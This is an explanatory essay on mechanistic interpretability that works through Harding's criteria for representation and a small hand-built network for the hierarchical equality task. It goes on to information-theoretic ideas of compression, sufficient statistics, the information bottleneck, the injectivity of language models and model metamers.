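# Compression and context: what makes part of a neural network a representation

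## What does it mean to say that a network represents something?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by a long series of multiplications and additions. The input numbers may stand for the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and the output numbers for a label or the next word. A training procedure adjusts a large network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. Because nobody wrote the rules the network follows, even the people who trained it usually cannot explain how it works. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain this, and its mechanistic branch looks for parts inside the network and works out what each one does.

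Researchers in this field often explain a network's behaviour by claiming that some part of it represents something, such as a dog's ear, the gender of a sentence's subject, or the fact that two shapes are the same. If a network labels a picture "dog" because some part of it represents the ear, it should label pictures less accurately without that representation. As Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), people in machine learning also use the word much more loosely, calling any internal state of a network a "representation", whatever it does. Calling a state a representation in that sense doesn't help explain behaviour, because every state is one. *Representation with a capital 'R'* similarly distinguishes basic encoding from encoding that has a function within the system. Only the more demanding sense needs an account, and giving one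 requires some vocabulary.

### Layers, activations and directions

A network consists of units, or neurons, that sit in layers. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, describes the plainest design, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Each connection has a weight, a number that training sets. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. So a unit with two inputs computes

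a = ReLU(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂)

and the result, a, is the unit's activation. Weights stay the same once training ends. Activations change with every input.

The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Two units give a point on a plane, and a thousand units give a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where the same arithmetic applies. A direction in this activation space assigns each unit a weight for adding up the activations. In a layer of two units, the direction (1, 1) tracks the sum of the activations and the direction (1, −1) tracks their difference. A single unit corresponds to a direction along one axis.

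Single units are awkward to work with because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Much current research therefore assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode things as directions. In the version given in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), each pattern that a layer encodes has a fixed vector, which gives its direction, and a coefficient, which measures how strongly the pattern is present in the current input. The layer's activations are the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient.

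The hypothesis may not hold everywhere. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) that learned to repeat strings of symbols. There, a vector's direction gives the symbol and its order of magnitude gives the symbol's place in the string, so no fixed direction stands for "this symbol in third place". They know of no case in a large pretrained language model where a variable that matters to the computation has a non-linear form like this.

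### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish between the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing inside the system that does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. In an image classifier, the vehicle might be a unit or a direction in activation space, and the content might be dog heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that the content is an external condition that is relevant to the task and makes sense of how the vehicles interact.

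Interpretability researchers more often speak of "features", and they use the word for both parts of the network and properties of the input. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, by a philosopher of cognitive science, traces this ambiguity through two papers that shaped the field. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that weights connect features to one another, which makes features parts of the network. They also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features", which makes features properties of the image. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, but at one point they also called curve detectors, which are parts of the network, a feature.

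Later papers have not settled on one use of "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the word for directions in activation space, which are vehicles, while *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) uses it for human-interpretable properties that activations encode, which are contents. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and components of circuits among the things called features, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the most careful definition of the group. It defines a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. A feature in this sense is a vehicle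 named after its content. The same review warns that any structure a researcher finds may be only one of several associated with the concept.

The distinction matters because the two senses go with different research questions. Finding a unit that is active for photographs of dogs answers a question about vehicles, but leaves open the question about content, which is whether the unit represents dogs, fluffy things, or whatever else dog photographs have in common. A reader who replied to *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* thought another distinction was harder to keep straight, the one between features that researchers find by their local statistics and features they find by their effect on the whole computation. Harding's criteria address this second distinction.

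### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding takes three conditions on representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse and makes them experimentally testable. They are applied to a network performing a task, divided at some layer so that the upstream part turns inputs into activations and the downstream part turns those activations into outputs. The candidate vehicle of representation is the whole set of activations that the task's inputs produce at that layer. A single activation is not enough, just as someone who sees one signal flag on a ship learns nothing from it without knowing which other flags the crew might have flown.

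The criterion of information requires that the pattern carry information about the property in question. Take a network that reads sentences, and let the property be whether a word is a noun or a verb. The usual tool is a probe, a separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict the property from the activations alone and then tries out on activations left aside for testing. If the probe tells nouns from verbs, the information is there. The reasoning has an exact form. Write H(Z) for the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z|h) for the uncertainty that remains once the activation h is known. The information that the activations carry about Z is the difference:

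I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

On average, a probe's cross-entropy loss (the standard measure of its error) cannot fall below H(Z|h), so a small loss guarantees that I(Z; h) is large. I(Z; h) may still be large when the loss is large, since a better probe might have achieved a lower loss.

Harding adds the criterion of use because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. For example, a probe might be able to tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones using the activations of a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, even though nothing later in the network depends on that information. A probe can't detect whether the network uses the information, but a researcher can test this by intervening, which means changing part of the network's state in the middle of a run and observing what happens to the output. Harding proposes an intervention called an ablation, which reduces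 the information about the property and leaves everything else as it was. If reducing the information that distinguishes nouns from verbs makes the network worse at judging grammar, the network was using that information.

It is hard to ablate the information about one property without affecting the rest, for two reasons. First, nobody knows how the downstream part reads the information, so Harding uses probes as a stand-in for it and requires that the ablation leave every successful and plausible probe less certain than before. Which probes are plausible depends on the downstream part (if it is linear, only linear probes qualify), and Harding regards the full answer as an open problem. Second, the same activations carry information about many properties, so ablating one may damage others. A drop in performance is therefore good evidence that the network uses the information only to the extent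 that the ablation affected nothing else.

The criterion of misrepresentation requires that a vehicle be able to represent something incorrectly, because a pattern of activations that could never be wrong would only be a correlate of the input. Harding gives a hypothetical example in which the language model BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explains the failure if the activations can stand for the wrong part of speech. The researcher can then test the suggestion with a second kind of intervention, which corrects the activation so that it stands for a noun. The model should then accept the sentence.

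Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient. The criteria also leave open whether any given network meets them. Duede doubts that there is a general reason to think networks do, since a network as a whole may represent its subject in the way a highly idealised scientific model does, while its individual units and weights stand for nothing in particular. That seems a sensible starting point. Anyone who claims that a particular part represents a particular content then has to show that it does, and the criteria describe how.

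### The hierarchical equality task

The hierarchical equality task is an example small enough to check by hand. A subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and "no" otherwise. A pair of circles and a pair of squares get "yes", as do a circle with a square and a square with a circle. A pair of circles alongside a circle and a square get "no". The task is about a relation between relations, and psychologists have used it to test for abstract thought since Premack introduced a version in 1983. Geiger and colleagues report that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, that pigeons and other primates have not been shown to, and that two-year-old children manage only with some symbolic help. Some theorists held that neural networks could not learn such relations in a way that generalises, but trained networks have since done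 so.

There is an obvious way to solve it. Let each object be a circle (0) or a square (1), and call the four objects A1 to A4. Three gates are enough:

```
B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0
B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0
C  = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0
```

This kind of gate, called XNOR, outputs 1 when its two inputs agree and 0 when they differ. B1 compares A1 and A2, B2 compares A3 and A4, and C compares the outputs of B1 and B2. We can intervene on this circuit as we would on a network. If we hold B2 at 1, it no longer depends on A3 and A4, so C copies B1. An interchange intervention overwrites a value with one taken from a run on another input.

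Geiger and colleagues also give a small neural network for the task, with weights that they chose by hand. It has four inputs, two layers of four units and one output. Here X1 to X4 are the inputs, H1 to H4 the first layer, K1 to K4 the second, and Y the output:

```
H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2)        K1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4)
H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)        K2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2)
H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4)        K3 = ReLU(H1 + H2)
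H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)        K4 = ReLU(H3 + H4)

Y  = ReLU(K1 + K2 − 0.99·K3 − 0.99·K4)
```

The answer is "yes" (C = 1) if Y is zero or less, and "no" if Y is positive. Since ReLU never returns a negative number, "yes" means that Y is zero.

A square and a circle, followed by a circle and a square, are encoded as (1, 0, 0, 1). The shapes differ within each pair, so the answer should be "yes". The first layer's output is also (1, 0, 0, 1). In the second layer, K1 and K2 are both 0 because the two pairs differ by the same amount, while K3 and K4 are both 1. The sum for the output is −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, so the answer is "yes".

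For two squares, then a circle and a square, the input is (1, 1, 0, 1). The first layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 1, 0, 1). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is positive, so the network correctly answers "no". Only this 0.01 separates the two answers. If the weights had been −1, the sum would have been zero here too, and the network would answer "yes" to everything.

The minus signs are a correction. Geiger and colleagues print the last two weights as +0.99, and with those the network fails whenever both pairs differ. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe a larger version of the same network, and their formula for its output subtracts both terms:

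| |a − b| − |c − d| | − (1 − ε)|a − b| − (1 − ε)|c − d|

Set ε to 0.01 and the weights are −0.99. The shorter paper seems to have lost a sign. There are sixteen possible inputs, and they fall into four groups:

| Pairs | Inputs | Correct answer | Y with −0.99 | Y with +0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 4 | yes | 0 (yes) | 0 (yes) |
| Only the first matches | 4 | no | 0.01 (no) | 1.99 (no) |
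| Only the second matches | 4 | no | 0.01 (no) | 1.99 (no) |
| Both differ | 4 | yes | 0 (yes) | 1.98 (no, wrong) |

The variable B1 in the circuit corresponds to the network's units H1 and H2 together, and B2 corresponds to H3 and H4 together. Each variable is 1 when its two units have equal activations and 0 otherwise. Testing whether the circuit and the network also agree under interventions is stricter than testing whether they give the same answers.

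As Geiger and colleagues argue, B2 meets Harding's criteria for representing "the second pair matches". It meets the information criterion because its value correlates perfectly with whether the pair matches, and the use criterion because the circuit needs the right value of B2 to get C right. B2 can also be wrong. If we feed in four squares and force B2 to 0, C comes out as 0 when it should be 1. We can do the same to the network. If we feed in four squares and overwrite H3 with 1, Y rises from 0 to 0.01.

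This error is artificial, since somebody had to tamper with the machine to produce it. Geiger and colleagues imagine a more natural one. Suppose a network behaves just like the circuit except that one pair of different objects puts it into the state that matching pairs normally produce, and its answer is wrong as a result. To say that the network misrepresents this pair as the same, we need a reason to prefer the original circuit over a second one that has the exception written into its version of B2. The second circuit would describe the network perfectly, and under that description there is no error inside the network. Perhaps the original, simpler circuit predicts better, or perhaps a larger system around the network treats the wrong answer as something to correct.

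### Two demands on B2

The second pair has four possible arrangements. B2 is 1 for two circles or two squares, and 0 for the two mixed arrangements. A function of the network's state is a summary if it takes few values and so treats many inputs alike. The inputs that give it the same value form an equivalence class. H3 and H4 already discard some of the information about the pair, since they are (0, 0) for both two circles and two squares. But they are (0, 1) for a circle followed by a square and (1, 0) for a square followed by a circle, and B2 drops that difference too. One requirement for B2 is that its value leave out which shapes appeared and in what order. If it kept them, it would be a copy of the pair, and the network would still have to compare the two shapes.

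The other demand is that something has to make the value 1 mean "same". B2 gets this determinate content from its relational context, meaning its connections to the rest of the network. The connections that fix this meaning run back to the shapes, which B2's own value leaves out. The digit itself and its downstream use are not enough, because C only checks whether B1 and B2 agree and would give the same answers if 1 meant "different" in both.

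## Why should a representation throw information away?

Every function of the input sorts the inputs into equivalence classes, as B2 does with the four arrangements of the second pair. The classes never overlap, because each input gets exactly one value. Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, writes this out for a layer of a network. If Φ(x) stands for the layer's activations on input x, two inputs are equivalent when Φ(x) = Φ(x′), and

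class of x = { x′ : Φ(x′) = Φ(x) }

The quotient is the set of all these equivalence classes, with each class treated as a single object. For the second pair of shapes alone, B2's quotient has two members, the class of matching pairs and the class of mixed pairs.

A summary retains only this division of inputs into classes. If we swapped the two values of B2, so that 0 went with matching pairs and 1 with mixed ones, the classes would stay the same, and anyone who knew about the swap could work out just as much about the shapes as before. A summary that puts every input in its own class retains everything about the input, and one that puts all inputs in a single class retains nothing.

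Beshkov shows that layers of ReLU units can merge inputs in two ways. Within a region of the input space where the layer computes one linear formula, it may flatten the region onto fewer dimensions. The layer may also send points from two different regions to the same place, much as folding a sheet of paper brings two points together. The example network does both. H1 and H2 depend only on X1 − X2, which is zero for two circles and for two squares, so the first layer flattens these two inputs onto the same point. K3 then adds H1 and H2 to give |X1 − X2|, which folds a circle followed by a square onto a square followed by a circle.

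### Counting bits in the example network

Each merger loses some information, which we can measure in bits. A bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 2 bits for 1/4. The uncertainty of a variable is the average of these values over its outcomes, weighted by probability. If the 16 inputs to the example network are equally likely, the input contains 4 bits, or 2 bits for each pair of shapes.

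In the first hidden layer, H1 and H2 are (0, 0) half the time, (1, 0) a quarter of the time and (0, 1) a quarter of the time. The average is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

A code can explain the half bit. Suppose 0 stands for a matching pair, 10 for a square followed by a circle and 11 for a circle followed by a square. Half of the messages are one digit long and half are two, so the average length is 1.5 digits. The two pairs together give the first layer 3 bits.

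The second layer depends only on whether each pair matches. It has four equally likely states, so it carries 2 bits. The output is 0 for eight inputs and 0.01 for the other eight, so it carries 1 bit.

B1 keeps 1 of the 1.5 bits that H1 and H2 hold about the first pair. It drops the order of the shapes, which carries one bit when the pair is mixed and none when it matches, or half a bit on average. These counts depend on how often each input occurs as well as on the network. If the subject saw only matching pairs, B1 would never change and would carry no information.

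### Reasons for wanting few classes

A copy of the input doesn't explain how the network gets from the shapes to the answer, because all of that computation still has to happen. This rules out a summary that puts each input in its own class, but it isn't a reason to have as few classes as possible.

H1 and H2 already merge two circles with two squares, so they pass this test while keeping half a bit that the network never needs. At the other extreme, the output has only two classes, but pointing to the output alone doesn't explain how the network arrived at it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish explanations that only reproduce a network's outputs from those that also match its internal steps. A summary has to lie between the input and the output to contribute to the second kind.

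People can also follow only a few variables at a time, and a network's workings may not fit that limit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if the conjecture is false. They also point out that making a description shorter doesn't always make it easier to understand, as with a zip file. Nina, an interpretability researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about JavaScript code that a program has shrunk to save space, and asks for descriptions that are modular as well as compressed. In the example network, the second layer's 2 bits could be one variable with four values or two yes-or-no variables, B1 and B2. Both versions retain the same information, but the one with two variables is more modular, because a reader can understand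 B1 without thinking about the second pair.

The most ambitious reason to throw information away is that a short description that still predicts well is more likely to hold for new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility, meaning that a system has structure if we can describe the process behind it in fewer bits than the observations take up. For an ideal pendulum, one equation and a starting position reproduce any number of readings. They also predict the next reading, which a list of past readings does not.

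Description length has to include both the rule and any data the rule doesn't account for. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) illustrates this with the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a fixed file of text from Wikipedia. An entrant could write the whole text into the decompression program and submit an empty file alongside it, but counting the program's length removes the advantage of doing so.

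The equality task shows how a short description can help. A table of answers for 16 inputs takes 16 bits, so there are 65,536 possible tables. A learner who considers all tables equally likely and has seen 15 of the answers has learned nothing about the sixteenth. If the learner assumes that the answer depends only on B1 and B2, the table has just four entries, and one example of each combination of B1 and B2 is enough to determine the answers for all 16 inputs.

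The assumption has to be right, though. Suppose the learner sorts the pairs by whether each item is a square. This also gives four classes, but one of them contains nine inputs. The correct answer is "yes" for five of these and "no" for four, so any single answer for the class is wrong at least four times. A summary with few values can also need a long definition. There are 65,536 ways to assign two values to 16 inputs, and most can't be defined much more briefly than by listing the value for each input. B1 is an exception because it can be defined as X1 = X2.

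*A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) describes a bound on the error in estimating mutual information from a limited sample, and the bound grows with the number of values the summary takes. So, given the same data, a researcher can trust measurements of a coarse summary more than those of a fine one. It doesn't follow that a network with fewer internal states will do better on new inputs. Whether trained networks compress at all is a separate, experimental question.

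### Sufficient statistics

None of these reasons tells us when to stop merging. Statisticians have an answer for cases where we want the summary to predict some particular variable Y. A function S of the data X is a sufficient statistic for Y if it preserves everything that the data tell us about Y:

I(S(X); Y) = I(X; Y)

If we toss a coin ten times to estimate its bias, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, because the order of the heads and tails adds no information about the bias. The full record of the tosses is also sufficient, as any complete copy of the data is. A minimal sufficient statistic is one that we can compute from any other sufficient statistic. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) describes it as the coarsest sufficient partition of the inputs, so merging any of its classes would lose information about Y. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient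 Statistic Learning* (2019) traces the idea to work by Lehmann and Scheffé in 1950 and Dynkin in 1951.

Every layer of the example network is sufficient for the answer, since the rest of the network computes the answer from it. The minimal sufficient statistic is the answer itself.

We can imagine generating the inputs backwards, by picking first the answer, then which pairs match, then the shapes. Together, B1 and B2 are a minimal sufficient statistic for the middle step, and the answer is a function of them. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) proves that whenever data come from a chain of random steps, the minimal sufficient statistic for each step is a function of the one for the step after it. A classifier could therefore work back through the chain, discarding more information at each layer. The theorem describes an ideal classifier and doesn't show whether training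 produces one.

Exact sufficiency is often too strict for real data. Suppose a human labeller has a 91% chance of labelling one photograph "dog" and a 92% chance of labelling another "dog". A minimal sufficient statistic must keep the two apart because their probabilities differ, and with enough cases like this it may merge almost nothing. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) states that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. A finite set of inputs always has one, because we can group the inputs that give the same probabilities for Y, but the groups may be too small to be useful. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* criticizes the definition for comparing a summary with every possible function, including functions that no practical network could compute. It instead uses summaries that are minimal among the functions a given kind of network can compute.

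### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, let a summary lose some information about Y if this saves enough information about X. They look for the summary T that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

I(X;T) is the number of bits that T retains about the input X, and we want it to be small. I(T;Y) is the number of bits that T provides about Y, the variable we want to predict, and we want it to be large. The number β, which is zero or more, sets how much weight the second quantity gets relative to the first. At β = 0 prediction has no weight, so the best summary puts every input in one class. As β rises, the best summary keeps more of the detail that helps predict Y.

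T can be partly random, in which case each input belongs to several classes with different probabilities. Tishby and colleagues show that the best assignment has the form

p(t|x) = p(t) / Z(x, β) × exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the class's predictions about Y differ from those we would make from the input itself. Inputs that support similar predictions therefore tend to share a class, so the two photographs can be grouped together. The penalty for each kind of error follows from the choice of Y, whereas earlier theories of lossy compression required someone to specify it in advance.

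We can try the objective on the example network, with the correct answer C as the variable to predict (the network already has an output unit called Y) and β set to 2:

| Summary T | Classes | I(X;T) | I(T;C) | I(X;T) − 2·I(T;C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 alone | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second hidden layer | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First hidden layer | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
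| Input | 16 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The output has the lowest score here and at any β above 1, while below 1 the constant does. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove that this happens whenever the input fully determines the label, as they believe it does in many if not most real classification problems. Changing β then doesn't produce a series of interesting summaries from coarse to fine. Fixing the number of bits that T may retain doesn't help much, because one of the best summaries is always trivial, such as reporting the answer half the time and a constant otherwise. Kolchinsky and colleagues also prove that the layers of an accurate classifier can differ in how much they compress but hardly at all in how well they predict. Likewise, in the table, I(X;T) falls from 4 to 1 between input and output while I(T;C) stays at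 1. These results hold approximately if the input almost determines the label.

B1 alone scores worse than a constant. If we know only whether the first pair matches, the answer is still equally likely to be "yes" or "no", but B1 and B2 together determine it. A researcher who applied the objective to single summaries, with the final answer as the target, would therefore discard B1. The objective would select B1 if the target were whether the first pair matches, but then the researcher would have to know what to look for.

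### Condensation

Condensation, a theory that Sam Eisenstat put forward in 2025, scores a whole set of summaries together. Demski explains it with an information desk whose clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the fetched text short, however much text is stored. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example in which a coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic. If each notebook holds one whole word, at 2 bits apiece, the clerk must fetch 4 bits to answer a question about two words. The two words together contain only 3 bits, because both notebooks record the topic. Moving the topic to its own notebook, tagged for all three words, reduces the fetched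 text to the minimum for every question. Eisenstat proved that any two sets of summaries that come close enough to the minimum must roughly agree. But the minimum can't always be reached. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that reaching it exactly requires, among other things, that each summary can be worked out from any one of the items it covers, as the topic can from any one word. The equality task fails this condition if the questions are the values of B1, B2 and C. Any two of them determine the third, so all three together contain 2 bits. But no two share any information that could go in a common notebook, so the clerk must fetch 3 bits from three separate notebooks.

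### Which differences may a summary drop?

Whoever uses the information bottleneck chooses the target, Y. Tishby and colleagues point out that a recording of speech can be compressed with either the transcript or the speaker's identity as the target, and a good summary for one may be useless for the other. In interpretability, Y is often a label that a researcher finds meaningful. The alternative is to merge two states if no later step in the network depends on the difference between them.

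We can apply this second test to H1 and H2 by combining each of their three states with every state of the second pair and checking whether the answer changes. For any given state of the second pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lead to the same answer, because the later units use only the sum of H1 and H2, while (0, 0) leads to the opposite answer. The resulting classes are those of B1, and we got them without suggesting "same" and "different" as labels. We need to test one pair while letting the other vary, because testing the whole layer at once would group all states with the same final answer, so the classes would only distinguish the network's outputs.

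A researcher's label can disagree with this test by making an unnecessary distinction or missing a necessary one. Suppose the label for a mixed pair is which shape comes first. A probe could read it perfectly from H1 and H2, but a summary that preserved it would keep a difference that affects nothing later. If the label is instead whether the pair contains a square, a summary based on it would merge two squares with a square and a circle, even though swapping one pair for the other changes the answer.

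Kirchner describes a similar disagreement in a trained network. A small four-layer language model learned the data with topics and words, and a weighted sum of its activations identified the topic with perfect accuracy. This feature (the vehicle) is about all three words if we judge it by its correlation with the data, but only about the second and third if we judge it by its effect on the model's predictions, because the model has to predict the first word before anything has revealed the topic. Kirchner thinks we should use correlation to study the structure of the data and effects to study the model's behaviour.

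Nina argues for starting from the later computation. Training shapes activations to work with the other components that process them, not to inform a human reader, so a researcher should ask which part of the information each component uses. Nina offers no experiment to support this, but the approach suits the purpose of explaining behaviour better than a label does, for the same reason that Harding requires evidence of use as well as information. It also means that there may be no single correct summary of the activations, because two components that process them may depend on different distinctions.

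The researcher's label is still needed to identify mistakes. In the imagined network with one misrepresented pair, no later step can distinguish that pair from a matching one, so the test puts them in the same class. Putting the misrepresented pair there is a mistake only if the class stands for "same".

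## Do a network's own activations discard anything?

The first hidden layer of the example network has only nine states for its 16 inputs, so some inputs share the same activations. This means the layer is not injective, since an injective function never sends two inputs to the same output. By contrast, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model as a whole almost never gives two prompts exactly the same activations, even though many of its components send different inputs to the same output. A common normalisation step, for instance, subtracts the average activation in a layer from each activation, so adding 5 to all of them beforehand doesn't change the result.

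### A theorem about exact equality

The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chatbots. A model of this kind reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes activations that depend on that token and the ones before it. Write r(s; θ) for the final activations at the last token of a prompt s, where θ stands for all of the model's weights. With probability 1,

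if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for every pair of prompts up to the model's maximum length.

The proof assumes random initial weights from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that every component is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near each point. ReLU fails this condition because it has a corner at zero, but Nikolaou and colleagues report that the activation functions in modern language models satisfy it. The theorem doesn't cover the example network, because it uses ReLU and because a person chose its weights.

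To see how the proof works, take two prompts and consider the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a plane has no area. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case. Such a setting is easy to construct. If the prompts differ at an earlier token, for example, a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) can copy that token's identity to the last position. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of merging the two prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it onto a set with no volume, so training doesn't merge the prompts either.

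They also looked for mergers in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from four collections of text and code and compared the last-token activations of every pair, about 5 billion pairs, in models including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. No two prompts had activations within 10⁻⁶ of each other at any layer they checked. The smallest distance in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. For a harder test, they picked the ten prompts with the closest activations, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and again found no collisions. They report that this test covered 343 billion pairs per model. That figure fits Gemma's vocabulary, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary would give about 13 billion.

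### Limited precision and approximate recovery

The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. If a layer has 4,096 units and stores each activation in 16 bits, its activations at the last token take up 65,536 bits. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, like Llama 3.1's, needs 17 bits per token. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are therefore more possible prompts than possible sets of activations at the last token, so some prompts must produce the same activations there. Nearly all of these possible prompts are gibberish. The argument also doesn't apply to the combined activations from every token, because their number grows with the length of the prompt.

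Nikolaou and colleagues also tested models whose weights had been rounded to 4 or 8 bits. They found no collisions, and the smallest distances in the last layer were about 1.5 to 5 times as large as before rounding. But rounding the weights isn't the same as rounding the activations, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect of limited precision.

They also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt one token at a time, trying candidates until the model's activations match the observed ones. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, in 28 seconds on average. It needs a layer's activations at every token. The last token's activations are enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

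Recovery still works if the error in the activations is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. With larger errors, another token may match better. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that these models are invertible only if we restrict the inputs to language. Without that restriction, an input that approximately reproduces a model's output may not resemble the original input at all.

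### The dispute over compression

Researchers had already argued for years about whether networks compress their inputs during training, much of it about the difference between exact and approximate merging. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on 4,096 equally likely inputs and tracked the two quantities in the bottleneck objective. At first, each layer gained information about both the input and the label. Then, for most of training, the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed this compression largely explained why deep networks do well on new examples.

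However, the exact amount of information in such a network can't fall in this way. If 4,096 equally likely inputs produce 4,096 different activation vectors, the layer contains 12 bits about the input, however close together the vectors are. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that this holds for almost all weights if the activation function is always increasing, as it was in these networks. If the inputs vary continuously, the information is infinite. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's estimate could change because they divided each unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin the activation fell into.

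We can see the effect of the bins in a single unit that computes tanh(wx). The function tanh is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1. Let the input x be −3, −1, 1 or 3, with equal probability:

| Weight w | Activations | Exact information | Information with 30 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | −0.995, −0.762, 0.762, 0.995 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | −0.99999997, −0.995, 0.995, 0.99999997 | 2 bits | 1 bit |

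As the weight grows, the binned information rises and then falls, although the four activations remain different throughout. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) derives the same pattern for continuous inputs. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, the compression disappeared from the hidden layers. Networks that didn't compress could still do well on new examples. Compression also didn't depend on the random selection of training examples at each step, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed as its cause. Saxe and colleagues found that layers do lose information about the parts of an input that are irrelevant to the task, but this happens while the network is learning the task, and the total information about the input may keep rising. They also object that the choice of bins is somewhat arbitrary,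 because the network itself doesn't bin its activations.

Adding noise to the activations while the network runs gives their information about the input a definite, finite value, because the noise makes nearby activations hard to tell apart. In these networks, Goldfeld and colleagues found that the information fell when activations for inputs of the same class clustered together. They concluded that the earlier binned measurements had also tracked clustering. But activations can cluster without merging. In a network that classified handwritten digits, nearly all of 10,000 images still had their own pattern in every layer when each unit's activations were sorted into only two bins.

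### Images that a network treats alike

Very different inputs can produce nearly the same activations. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded the activations that a photograph produced at one stage of an image network. They then adjusted an image of random noise in small steps until its activations at that stage were almost the same. They call the result a model metamer, after metamers in human perception, which are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as certain mixtures of light.

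A metamer had to match its photograph much more closely than random pairs of training images matched each other, and the network had to give both the same label. Groups of about 20 people sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Across ten image networks, people did worse on metamers matched at later stages. For the last stages, many metamers looked like noise and people's accuracy was close to chance. Results were similar for two speech networks and for image networks trained without labels. Training a network on images altered to fool it made its late-stage metamers easier to recognise, but still harder than natural images.

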